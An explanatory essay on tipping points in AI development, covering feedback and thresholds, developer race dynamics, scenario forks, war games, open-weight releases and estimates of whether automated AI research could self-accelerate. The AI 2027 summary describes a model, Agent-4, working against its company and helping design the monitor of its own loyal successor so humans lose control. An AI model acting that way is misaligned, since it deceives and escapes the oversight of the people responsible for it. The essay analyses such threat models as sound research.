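# Finding tipping points in AI development in advance, and judging what a small decision can change

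## What a tipping point is and why AI development may have some

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedback moves it to a different state, so that a small push has a large and lasting effect. The phrase comes from research by Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling on American neighbourhoods that white residents left in large numbers once the share of black residents passed some level. Climate scientists began using it in the 2000s for ice sheets, forests and ocean currents, and people now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from AI pioneers that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Such a warning assumes, rightly or wrongly, that ordinary decisions stop making much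 difference after a certain moment.

### Feedback, threshold, persistence

Researchers in different fields use "tipping point" to mean different things. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that genuine cases share three properties: reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence.

Feedback is a loop in which a change in some quantity comes back round to affect the same quantity. Balancing feedback works against the change, as a thermostat does. Reinforcing feedback adds to it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Reinforcing feedback is everywhere, though, and most of it never tips anything. What matters is its strength, which Abrams and colleagues write as a loop gain, g. Each trip round the loop multiplies the latest change by g:

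Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Suppose an outside push raises some quantity by 10 units. With a gain g of 0.8, the loop adds 8 units, then 6.4, then 5.1, and so on, until the total levels off at 50. The system has not tipped, even though the loop has multiplied the push by five. With g = 1.1, the loop adds 11 units, then 12.1, then 13.3, and the additions keep growing until something else in the system changes.

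The threshold is the set of conditions at which the gain reaches 1. Before reaching it, a system may respond only mildly to pressure, so people miss the threshold. The quantity that tips, such as the tree cover of a rainforest, is the state variable, and its value shows which side of the threshold the system is on. The conditions that push it there, such as temperature and rainfall, are the control parameters, and there is usually more than one. For example, Abrams and colleagues say the Amazon might survive 50% deforestation or collapse at 20%, depending on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. A threshold given as a single number therefore applies only when the other conditions are held fixed, which people usually don't mention.

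Persistence means that the new state stays when the push goes away. A lake that fertiliser run-off has turned murky does not clear when the run-off falls back to its old level. The run-off has to fall much further, because the murk keeps out the plants that would clean the water. Hysteresis is the scientific term for this gap between the level that triggers a change and the level that reverses it. Persistence is a weaker condition than irreversibility. A collapsed power grid, for example, does not restart by itself, but repair crews can restart it. Lock-in is the strongest form of persistence, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse.

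*Global Tipping Points* (2023), a large assessment of climate and social thresholds, uses a looser definition that allows tipping points to be gradual or reversible. The looser definition seems right about speed. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, conclude that abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping point. An ice sheet that has passed one, for example, may take a thousand years to collapse. Persistence is worth keeping in the definition, because someone making a decision mostly needs to know whether a mistake can be undone.

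### A crowd of 100 people

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the best-known small example. Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

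If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The replacement raises the crowd's average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let p(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then the general rule is p(t + 1) = F(p(t)), and the riot stops growing where F(p) = p. In the original crowd, each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 and a single substitution stops the riot.

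No real crowd has evenly spaced thresholds, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and changed only how widely people differ. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just past 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is the same. A wider spread puts more people at the low end, and at the critical spread there are just enough of them to keep the riot growing.

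Granovetter's co-workers also simulated crowds in which friends count for more than strangers. The crowd that had produced one rioter still rarely produced more than five to ten, but almost any such influence stopped the full riot in the other crowd, most often leaving one rioter. The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents have the evenly spaced thresholds, 37% of the crowds contain no one with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So in just over half of all crowds, at most one person riots. When a system is close enough to a threshold for one person to change the outcome, chance can change it too, which limits how confidently anyone can steer it.

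In the simple version of the model, nobody ever leaves the riot, so the model can't show whether a riot would last. Granovetter notes that if people can leave, some departures can lead to more.

Thresholds have proved harder to identify in real life than in hypothetical cases. Krueger and colleagues recount that early studies of American neighbourhoods found no universal tipping point. Later statistical work found thresholds that differed from city to city. Between 1970 and 2010, tipping came to depend less on racial attitudes and more on whether residents had housing options elsewhere, which suggests a different mechanism from the one in Schelling's model. A model can correctly describe the shape of a change but be wrong about its cause, and a policy aimed at the wrong cause will probably fail.

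### Three ways to cross a threshold

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip, and a real case may combine them.

- **Slow change in conditions.** Outside conditions shift gradually until the old state stops being stable. Run-off into the lake builds up year after year, and one year the clear state no longer exists. Mathematicians call this bifurcation-induced tipping.
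- **A chance shock.** Conditions stay put, and a random disturbance throws the system across. The closer the line, the smaller the shock that will do it. This is noise-induced tipping.
- **Change too fast to follow.** The old state exists throughout and merely moves, but it moves faster than the system can keep up. This is rate-induced tipping.

Rate-induced tipping, the least familiar kind, happens when a system's resting point moves too fast for the system to keep up. In the simplest model Ashwin and colleagues use, the resting point drifts at a steady speed v and the system closes any gap at a rate k, so it trails behind by a distance of v/k. The system tips if that distance is greater than a limit R. If k is 0.5 per month and R is 3 units, a drift of 1 unit a month leaves a gap of 2, and the system copes. A drift of 2 units a month leaves a gap of 4, and the system tips, although the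 resting point may end up in the same place in both cases.

This mechanism appeals to people who worry about AI because laws, institutions and safety methods might cope with a given level of capability if it arrives over ten years but fail if it arrives in one. This is an analogy, and nobody knows the values of k and R for a government.

The mechanism also affects what warning to expect. A system that slow change is pushing towards a threshold tends to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers can sometimes detect this. Abrams and colleagues point out that tipping caused by shocks or by overly rapid change gives no such signal. They also note that a system that responds slowly can briefly cross a threshold and return without tipping.

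Historians and political scientists have their own terms for much of this. Path dependence means that a system's outcome depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Countries that built coal and oil infrastructure early still have its sunk costs and supply chains, even where renewable energy is now the better choice. A critical juncture is a short period in which the usual constraints loosen and people's choices set the path for a long time afterwards. It usually contains one or more branch points, moments when a choice or event determines which of several possible futures follows. A branch point is a tipping point only if feedback then amplifies its effect.

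### The two feedbacks that matter most in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Building such a model takes a lot of skilled work, including thinking of improvements, writing code, running experiments on expensive computers and judging the results. The developers are now handing this work to AI, which already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of the research. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that both companies warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

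Better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, which creates a feedback loop. The loop is slowed because the easy improvements come first and because experiments need chips, which clever thinking can't supply. The loop's gain exceeds 1 if each improvement adds more research capacity than finding the next one requires.

Informed people disagree about whether self-improving AI is near. Leading labs think it is, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The labs know things that outsiders do not, but they also have a product to sell, so their forecasts alone should not settle the question.

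The other loop runs between the developers. When one speeds up, its rivals have more to lose by being careful, so some of them speed up too, which gives the first developer less reason to slow down. Granovetter's crowd is a good model of this. Suppose there are five developers, and each will race, meaning develop at full speed, once the number of others racing reaches its threshold. With thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all five race. If the developer with threshold 1 decides to wait until two others are racing, only the developer with threshold 0 races, so one company's decision has kept four of the five from racing.

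This is a toy example and deserves little weight. Real developers do not have fixed thresholds, and unlike Granovetter's rioters, they guess at one another's plans before acting. Krueger and colleagues warn more generally that results from one model do not carry over to another system until someone has checked the assumptions. Even under more realistic assumptions, an observer who saw five companies racing at full speed could probably infer very little about how much any of them wanted to race.

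The two loops also reinforce each other. As AI speeds up research, a small lead becomes more valuable, which makes it harder for rivals to hold back. As they race harder, they hand research over to AI sooner. This interaction is a large part of the reason to expect tipping points in AI development, though it does not establish that there are any.

### What does not count as a tipping point

Most things that people call tipping points in AI are something else.

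People most often mistake rapid growth for a tipping point. A quantity that doubles every year grows very fast, but it grows by the same factor each year, so no particular year marks a threshold. Abrams and colleagues apply their test to smartphones, which spread with strong network effects and a good deal of lock-in, and conclude that there was no sharp threshold. Fast change can also reverse. Lenton, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, mention road traffic, which dropped during the COVID-19 pandemic and then came back. They add that even change with a gain above 1 can sometimes be stopped partway, for example when a government withdraws its support for a new technology.

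Observers choose milestones, and a milestone need not be a tipping point. Lenton and colleagues warn against assuming that drivers will switch to electric cars once they cost the same as petrol cars. The switch may come later, if charging points are scarce, or earlier. Similarly, people may treat AI writing half of a company's code as a milestone because 50% is a round number, but reaching it need not change anything in the research loop.

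An important event can have enormous effects without any amplification. If a government bans an AI product and the next government repeals the ban, the effect is as large and lasts as long as the ban. If the ban makes it easier for a second country to pass one, and those two bans make it easier for a third, that feedback is worth examining. For this reason, *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) repeats a rule for case studies from earlier work, which is that a claim of a tipping point needs evidence of the feedback mechanism, not just of fast change.

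Some researchers would rather drop the phrase "tipping point" altogether. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object that "point" implies one definite threshold where there may be none. Their example is the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. One review put the threshold for its collapse somewhere between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming, and in at least some climate models the current collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. Kopp and colleagues also object that talk of a final straw hides the decades of build-up before it.

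These are good objections, and they apply at least as strongly to AI, whose development has only one short history. They are reasons to avoid predicting a date or a single number, but they are much weaker against a claim that includes a specific feedback loop, the conditions that matter and a range. Someone who hears that AI development is approaching a tipping point can therefore ask whether there is a loop whose gain could pass 1, how near the conditions for it are, and what a small decision would change if it came in time. A small decision here means a choice that one company, committee or official can make while giving up little compared with the difference in outcome.

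## Listing candidate tipping points and stating them so they can be tested

People find candidate tipping points mostly by imagining futures in detail and noticing where they diverge. They write scenarios, draw diagrams of what depends on what, and play war games. These methods find many more branch points than tipping points, so someone has to restate each candidate in a form that others can check.

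### Scenarios that fork

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known fork. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. In October, safety researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. Humans lose control of the future in the ending where the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and keep control in the ending where the company slows down.

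The vote by itself is only a branch point, but what follows could make it a tipping point. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor helps design the system that monitors it. Officials see no bad news, so they give the successor more authority, which makes bad news harder to find. In the story, humans probably have their last plausible chance to regain control in December 2027, about two months after the vote. The committee could presumably have changed its mind during those months, so the threshold comes later than the vote.

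The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose its forks more systematically. The two starting variables in CFG's *The future of AI* are whether automated research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Combined with some other factors, these produce five scenarios with two endings each.

In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress slows until the leading company gambles on a training run five times larger than any public one. If the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a useful, ordinary technology. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model four months later, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The ending depends on whether the training run works, which nobody decides. The important decision is whether to publish the rival model, and it comes later, in only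 one ending.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, which has also built a numerical model of delays. It is a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained its main choice to Lawfare in August 2026. American presidential candidates in 2028 argue over a flowchart with five plans:

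- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or even missile strikes.
- Plan S is a deal with China to shut development down.
- Plan A, which the authors favour, is a deal with China to advance slowly and let each side inspect the other's work.

Any list of candidate tipping points has gaps. Kokotajlo said that the flowchart leaves out the option of slowing down alone and hoping that China follows. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wondered why the US government does not simply take over the AI companies.

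Working through Plan A also turned up a candidate tipping point that is not on the flowchart. While the deal holds, the world keeps building data centres, so if the deal breaks down, the race resumes with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo guesses that 10 times the computing power makes research about 3 times faster, and 100 times makes it about 10 times faster. A deal could therefore make its own collapse more dangerous, so the plan includes a way to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. This problem might well have gone unnoticed if the plan had stopped at "make a deal with China".

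### Graphs of branch points

A directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, shows together all the paths that scenarios follow one at a time. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, drew one with four outcomes. In the first, a single AI gains an advantage that nobody can counter. In the second, several powerful AIs exist but none has gained such an advantage, though one still might. In the third, society depends on a web of AI systems that nobody can switch off. In the fourth, AI never reaches human level. The outcome depends on six constraints, such as limits on how far an AI can improve its own design. The first outcome occurs only if the AI overcomes or avoids all six.

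A graph like this separates questions that people can settle now from those they can't. One they can settle now is whether energy alone will keep machines below the human level. The human brain does roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, which is 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. Takahashi puts the thermodynamic minimum for a digital calculation at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The brain therefore uses about a thousand times the minimum, so energy alone will not keep machines below the human level.

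In another branch, one AI gains a temporary lead by luck. If it can turn that lead into a decisive advantage before the others catch up, a chance event has fixed the outcome. Otherwise, the lead disappears. This is close to a testable claim. The state variable is the time needed to secure the advantage divided by the time the others need to catch up, and the threshold is 1.

However, the graph has no dates or probabilities, and most of its branches depend on questions of physics or engineering that a committee can't decide. One exception is whether designers can limit an AI's tendency to acquire resources.

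Another way to list candidates is to start with outcomes that would be hard to undo and work backwards to the decisions that lead to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a starting list that includes new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space.

### War games

In a war game, the players make the decisions that a scenario writer would have to invent. In Intelligence Rising, a war game from researchers at Cambridge and Oxford, four teams typically play governments and technology companies. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

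Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain the rules of the game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Each turn covers two years. Every team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have picked. Teams can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a further roll usually determines whether that AI is safe.

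The paper draws on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Good endings almost always involved coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete, and pausing before building the most advanced AI often helped too. Bad endings had several recurring causes. Companies put off safety work until the last moment, the side in second place attacked the leader in quite a few games, and a change of US president from Democrat to Republican usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, and at least one team usually cheated on it.

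In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players worked on AI or its governance, or were training to. This suggests that the decisions that matter come earlier, because by the last turn nobody is willing to stop. But players at the end of a long afternoon lose nothing real by taking the risk, so a company's directors might be more careful.

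Some of the patterns come from the game's rules rather than the players' choices. If several teams deploy at once, each makes its own safety roll, and a single failure causes a bad ending for everyone. If each roll has an 80% chance of success, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three, even if the race has made nobody careless. The designers also made companies pull ahead of governments that fail to act early, so the slowness of governments in the game is weak evidence about real ones.

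The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report recurring patterns but give few counts. Running more games would not fix this by itself. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes a programme that has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI, but even hundreds of games cannot test an assumption they all share.

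### Hypotheses, not evidence

Sceptics can object that a fork in a story shows only what its writers believe or what the story needed. The writers themselves provide much of the support for this objection. The *AI 2027* team finished one ending, then wrote the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, says that America is wise in *AI 2040* "by narrative fiat". He adds that the story has an intelligence explosion soon after 2040 only for "narrative flow", and that waiting until 2100 might be better.

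Authors may also have a stake in the tipping points they propose. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has published two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether America defends its lead in computing power. That may be the most important tipping point, but it is also the one we would expect an American developer to choose.

Changing one assumption can make a fork much less important. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each a month behind. A committee vote to stop OpenBrain there would gain only about a month, unless the committee could stop the competitors too.

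Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors talk to one another. CFG, for example, gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the one behind *AI 2027*. A fork that appears in several scenarios may therefore have spread from one to another.

The objection is right that a story in which a committee's vote decides the future, however vivid, is no reason to think that a real vote will. But scenarios and games are still useful for producing hypotheses, as long as someone tests them afterwards. For example, *AI 2027* describes a specific mechanism, AI systems that design and monitor their own successors, and outsiders can check how far real companies have gone in that direction.

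### Six entries

A candidate is ready for testing when someone can fill in six entries:

1. The two outcomes, described so that an observer could tell which one had happened.
2. The state variable.
3. The reinforcing feedback.
4. The threshold value, or at least a range, with the other conditions that it depends on.
5. The cost of reversal once the system is past the threshold.
6. Who decides, and by when.

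An empty entry shows what work a claim still needs, but does not refute it. The committee vote in *AI 2027* has clear outcomes, a feedback, a decision-maker and a date, but no threshold value. The story gives the month in which control slips away, but no quantity that an observer could track beforehand. One possibility is the share of the monitoring that humans could still do without help from the AI they suspect. Until someone picks a quantity like that and measures it, nobody can say how near a real company is to the tipping point.

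### A worked example: publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access, and others publish them. Suppose a frontier developer is considering publishing the weights of its best model.

People who call this a point of no return often conflate the claim that nobody can take the model back with the claim that misuse will outpace defence.

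| Entry | Nobody can take the model back | Misuse outruns defence |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | The developer can still withdraw or change the model, or strangers hold working copies | Defenders keep damage within bounds, or attacks grow faster than defences |
| State variable | Number of complete copies outside the developer's control | New successful attacks that each successful attack leads to |
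| Feedback | People copy the copies | Attackers may spend their profits on more attacks |
| Threshold value | In practice, the first public upload | 1 in principle, but nobody knows what model capability would bring it about |
| Cost of reversal | No sum of money would be enough | Unknown; better defences might bring attacks back down |
| Who decides, by when | The developer's leadership, before the upload | The developer, governments and software companies, by an unknown date |

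The first claim is easy to fill in. The loop gain is above 1 if each copy leads to more than one new copy before someone deletes it, and a popular model reaches that level almost immediately. In CFG's Plateau scenario, governments respond to the hacking by banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By then, outsiders have broken the published model's safeguards, so the ban can affect only later models.

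An irreversible release can still be unimportant, because other developers publish weights too, and an equally capable open model would probably have appeared eventually. If open models trail the best closed ones by L months, and a developer waits m months before publishing, the release makes the capability public L − m months sooner, or no sooner if m is at least L.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies lead China by "something like six months", which gives a rough value for L. His offhand estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but the strongest open models are now Chinese, so open models probably trail closed ones by at least that much. If L is six months, publishing immediately brings the capability forward by six months, and publishing after a four-month wait brings it forward by two. If L is 12 months, the same releases bring it forward by 12 months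 and eight months.

Whether six months matter depends on the second claim, which also has the important gaps. If a model that attackers can freely modify would overwhelm hospitals and small firms today, but not after six months of repairs to their software, the release does great harm. The six months change much less if defenders could already cope, or still could not cope after the repairs. Researchers could narrow the gaps in this claim by comparing how fast attackers exploit newly found flaws with how fast organisations fix them, before and after a major open release.

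Knowing how long a published model's safeguards last would also help. In CFG's story, the company withholds the software that turns its model into a reliable agent and adds safeguards meant to survive retraining. Volunteers soon write their own agent software, and by December 2027 a research group has defeated the safeguards without making the model worse. Before deciding whether to release a model, a real developer could pay outsiders to try to defeat its safeguards without making it worse.

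Wrongly publishing a model's weights is harder to correct than wrongly waiting, because the developer cannot take the weights back. That is a reason to wait if the developer or the defenders will use the time. But waiting also holds back the benefits of open models. CFG points out that these models encourage innovation and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and in its Plateau scenario governments value them because public services can use them without exposing sensitive data. Calling the decision small would require showing that the lost benefits are minor compared with the harm that waiting prevents, which is impossible for now because the threshold is missing.

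## Locating the point at which AI research speeds itself up

Researchers have probably done more to locate a threshold for the loop in which AI improves AI research than for any other candidate tipping point. They compare how much each software improvement adds to research capacity with how much research effort the next improvement will require. They express this comparison as a single number, the returns to research effort, r, and the threshold is r = 1.

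Most of this work concerns only software (here, algorithms, training methods and data). A company can use better software on its existing chips almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Researchers therefore usually model a fixed number of chips and ask whether software progress could keep accelerating without more of them.

### Deriving the threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress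 is slowing down.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up whenever the next doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

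To put this generally, let I be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research work done so far, and let A be the efficiency of the software. Then:

A = I^r

Each doubling of I brings r doublings of A, so one doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it. Full automation makes the effort available each month proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times the work and has twice the workforce to do it. Compared with the previous doubling, it takes this many times as long:

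2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 57 months | 295 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 1.5 months | 52 months |

Once research is fully automated, r acts as the loop gain. Before then, r could be above 1 for years without causing runaway progress, because better software doesn't increase the number of human researchers. If r is above 1, a company crosses the threshold as AI does a growing share of its research. If r is below 1, there is no threshold, and automation gives a boost that fades.

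Software progress can be very fast even when each doubling in efficiency takes longer than the last. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times more efficient in roughly 300 days. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the same improvement takes 40 months. Learning that r was below 1 would therefore be only limited comfort, because the pace at the moment of automation matters as much, at least for the first few years.

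That pace depends on how many AI researchers a company can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

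### Why the series cannot run to its end

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. The first 20, which make the software a million times more efficient, would take all but about 17 days of that time, and the rest would have to happen in those 17 days.

Nobody in this debate seems to think that software could double infinitely many times in a finite period. The formula gives that result because it treats improvement as continuous and sets no minimum time for a doubling. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. As software approaches physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

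Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models the process as separate rounds instead of a continuous one. In each round, an AI system helps to design a better one, and the company trains the new system and puts it to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so total progress by that date is finite, however large the gains are. Infinite progress by a fixed date would require generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit.

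This limit might take effect through training runs, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the series with r = 1.5, the seventh doubling takes three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the doublings would stop getting shorter at that point, almost four years in, and software would then improve 16-fold a year. Developers have some ways to avoid this delay, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training or making training more efficient. A single run could also bring more than one doubling.

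Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have three phases. Growth would accelerate as AI takes over the research and the rounds shorten, continue at a fast but steady rate once they can't shorten further, and then level off. The ceiling might be the limit of what silicon chips or neural networks can do, well short of any limit on intelligence itself.

So r = 1 is still useful as the point where acceleration begins, but we can learn little from it about where acceleration ends. Ord also warns against reading too much into a run of rising growth rates. A measure of AI capability that grew by 10%, then 20%, then 30% in successive months would be accelerating, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

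### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is about 2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and measured efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

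Chan and colleagues turned the central estimates into a forecast. They split r into λ, which measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so that r = λ/β. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from today's pace of one doubling about every 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times faster after nine doublings, or about 17 months. The forecast assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

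The value of λ looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times faster, even though Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work among the things that slow research. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in this kind of model. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives a tenfold pace after about 23 months. Correcting λ therefore changes the forecast fairly little, and the bigger doubts are about r.

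Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models rely on ideas from computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by how much AI companies spend on each, inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency roughly tripled, which puts r just below 1. This method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI used, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

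Efficiency is even harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates of its growth. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of running open models. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs grow. Without that factor, the gain was about 2.6-fold over the whole period. Dividing each growth rate by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff gives an r of about 1.4 for the highest estimate and 0.1 for the lowest.

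The low estimate may better fit an explosion on a fixed number of chips, because innovations that depend on ever-larger training runs would lose much of their value. Chan and colleagues agree that this problem biases estimates of r upwards, but they also give reasons why r might be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

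All these estimates also come from periods when research inputs grew far more slowly than they would in an explosion. Ho and Whitfill doubt that a model designed for economies growing at a few per cent a year applies when the workforce grows by orders of magnitude. A central estimate above 1 is some evidence that the threshold exists, but not enough to rely on.

### Whether researchers can do without experiments

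AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips for experiments, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting. They might also think harder about which experiments to run, or learn what they need from smaller ones.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case:

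- **σ above 1.** Researchers can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion requires only that r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** More researchers always help, but their contribution counts only in proportion to their share of research spending.
- **σ below 1.** A fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

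Whitfill and Wu think the requirement in the last case is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human team of constant size could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves one-third for researchers. Even in the middle case, where σ is 1, they have to divide their estimates of r by three, which brings every central estimate below 1, including the optimistic ones.

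Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Their simplest model gives σ = 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. A second model counts only experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and these become more expensive as the runs grow. It gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing. More efficient software wouldn't help either, because it makes the experiments and the largest training runs cheaper by the same proportion.

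The two answers come from the same 27 data points, one for each company and year, and neither deserves much confidence. The second is particularly weak because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of what the company used for training. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes it very hard to estimate the effect of a change.

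So the choice between the models depends mostly on how well small experiments predict large ones. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs, as Chan and colleagues note, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

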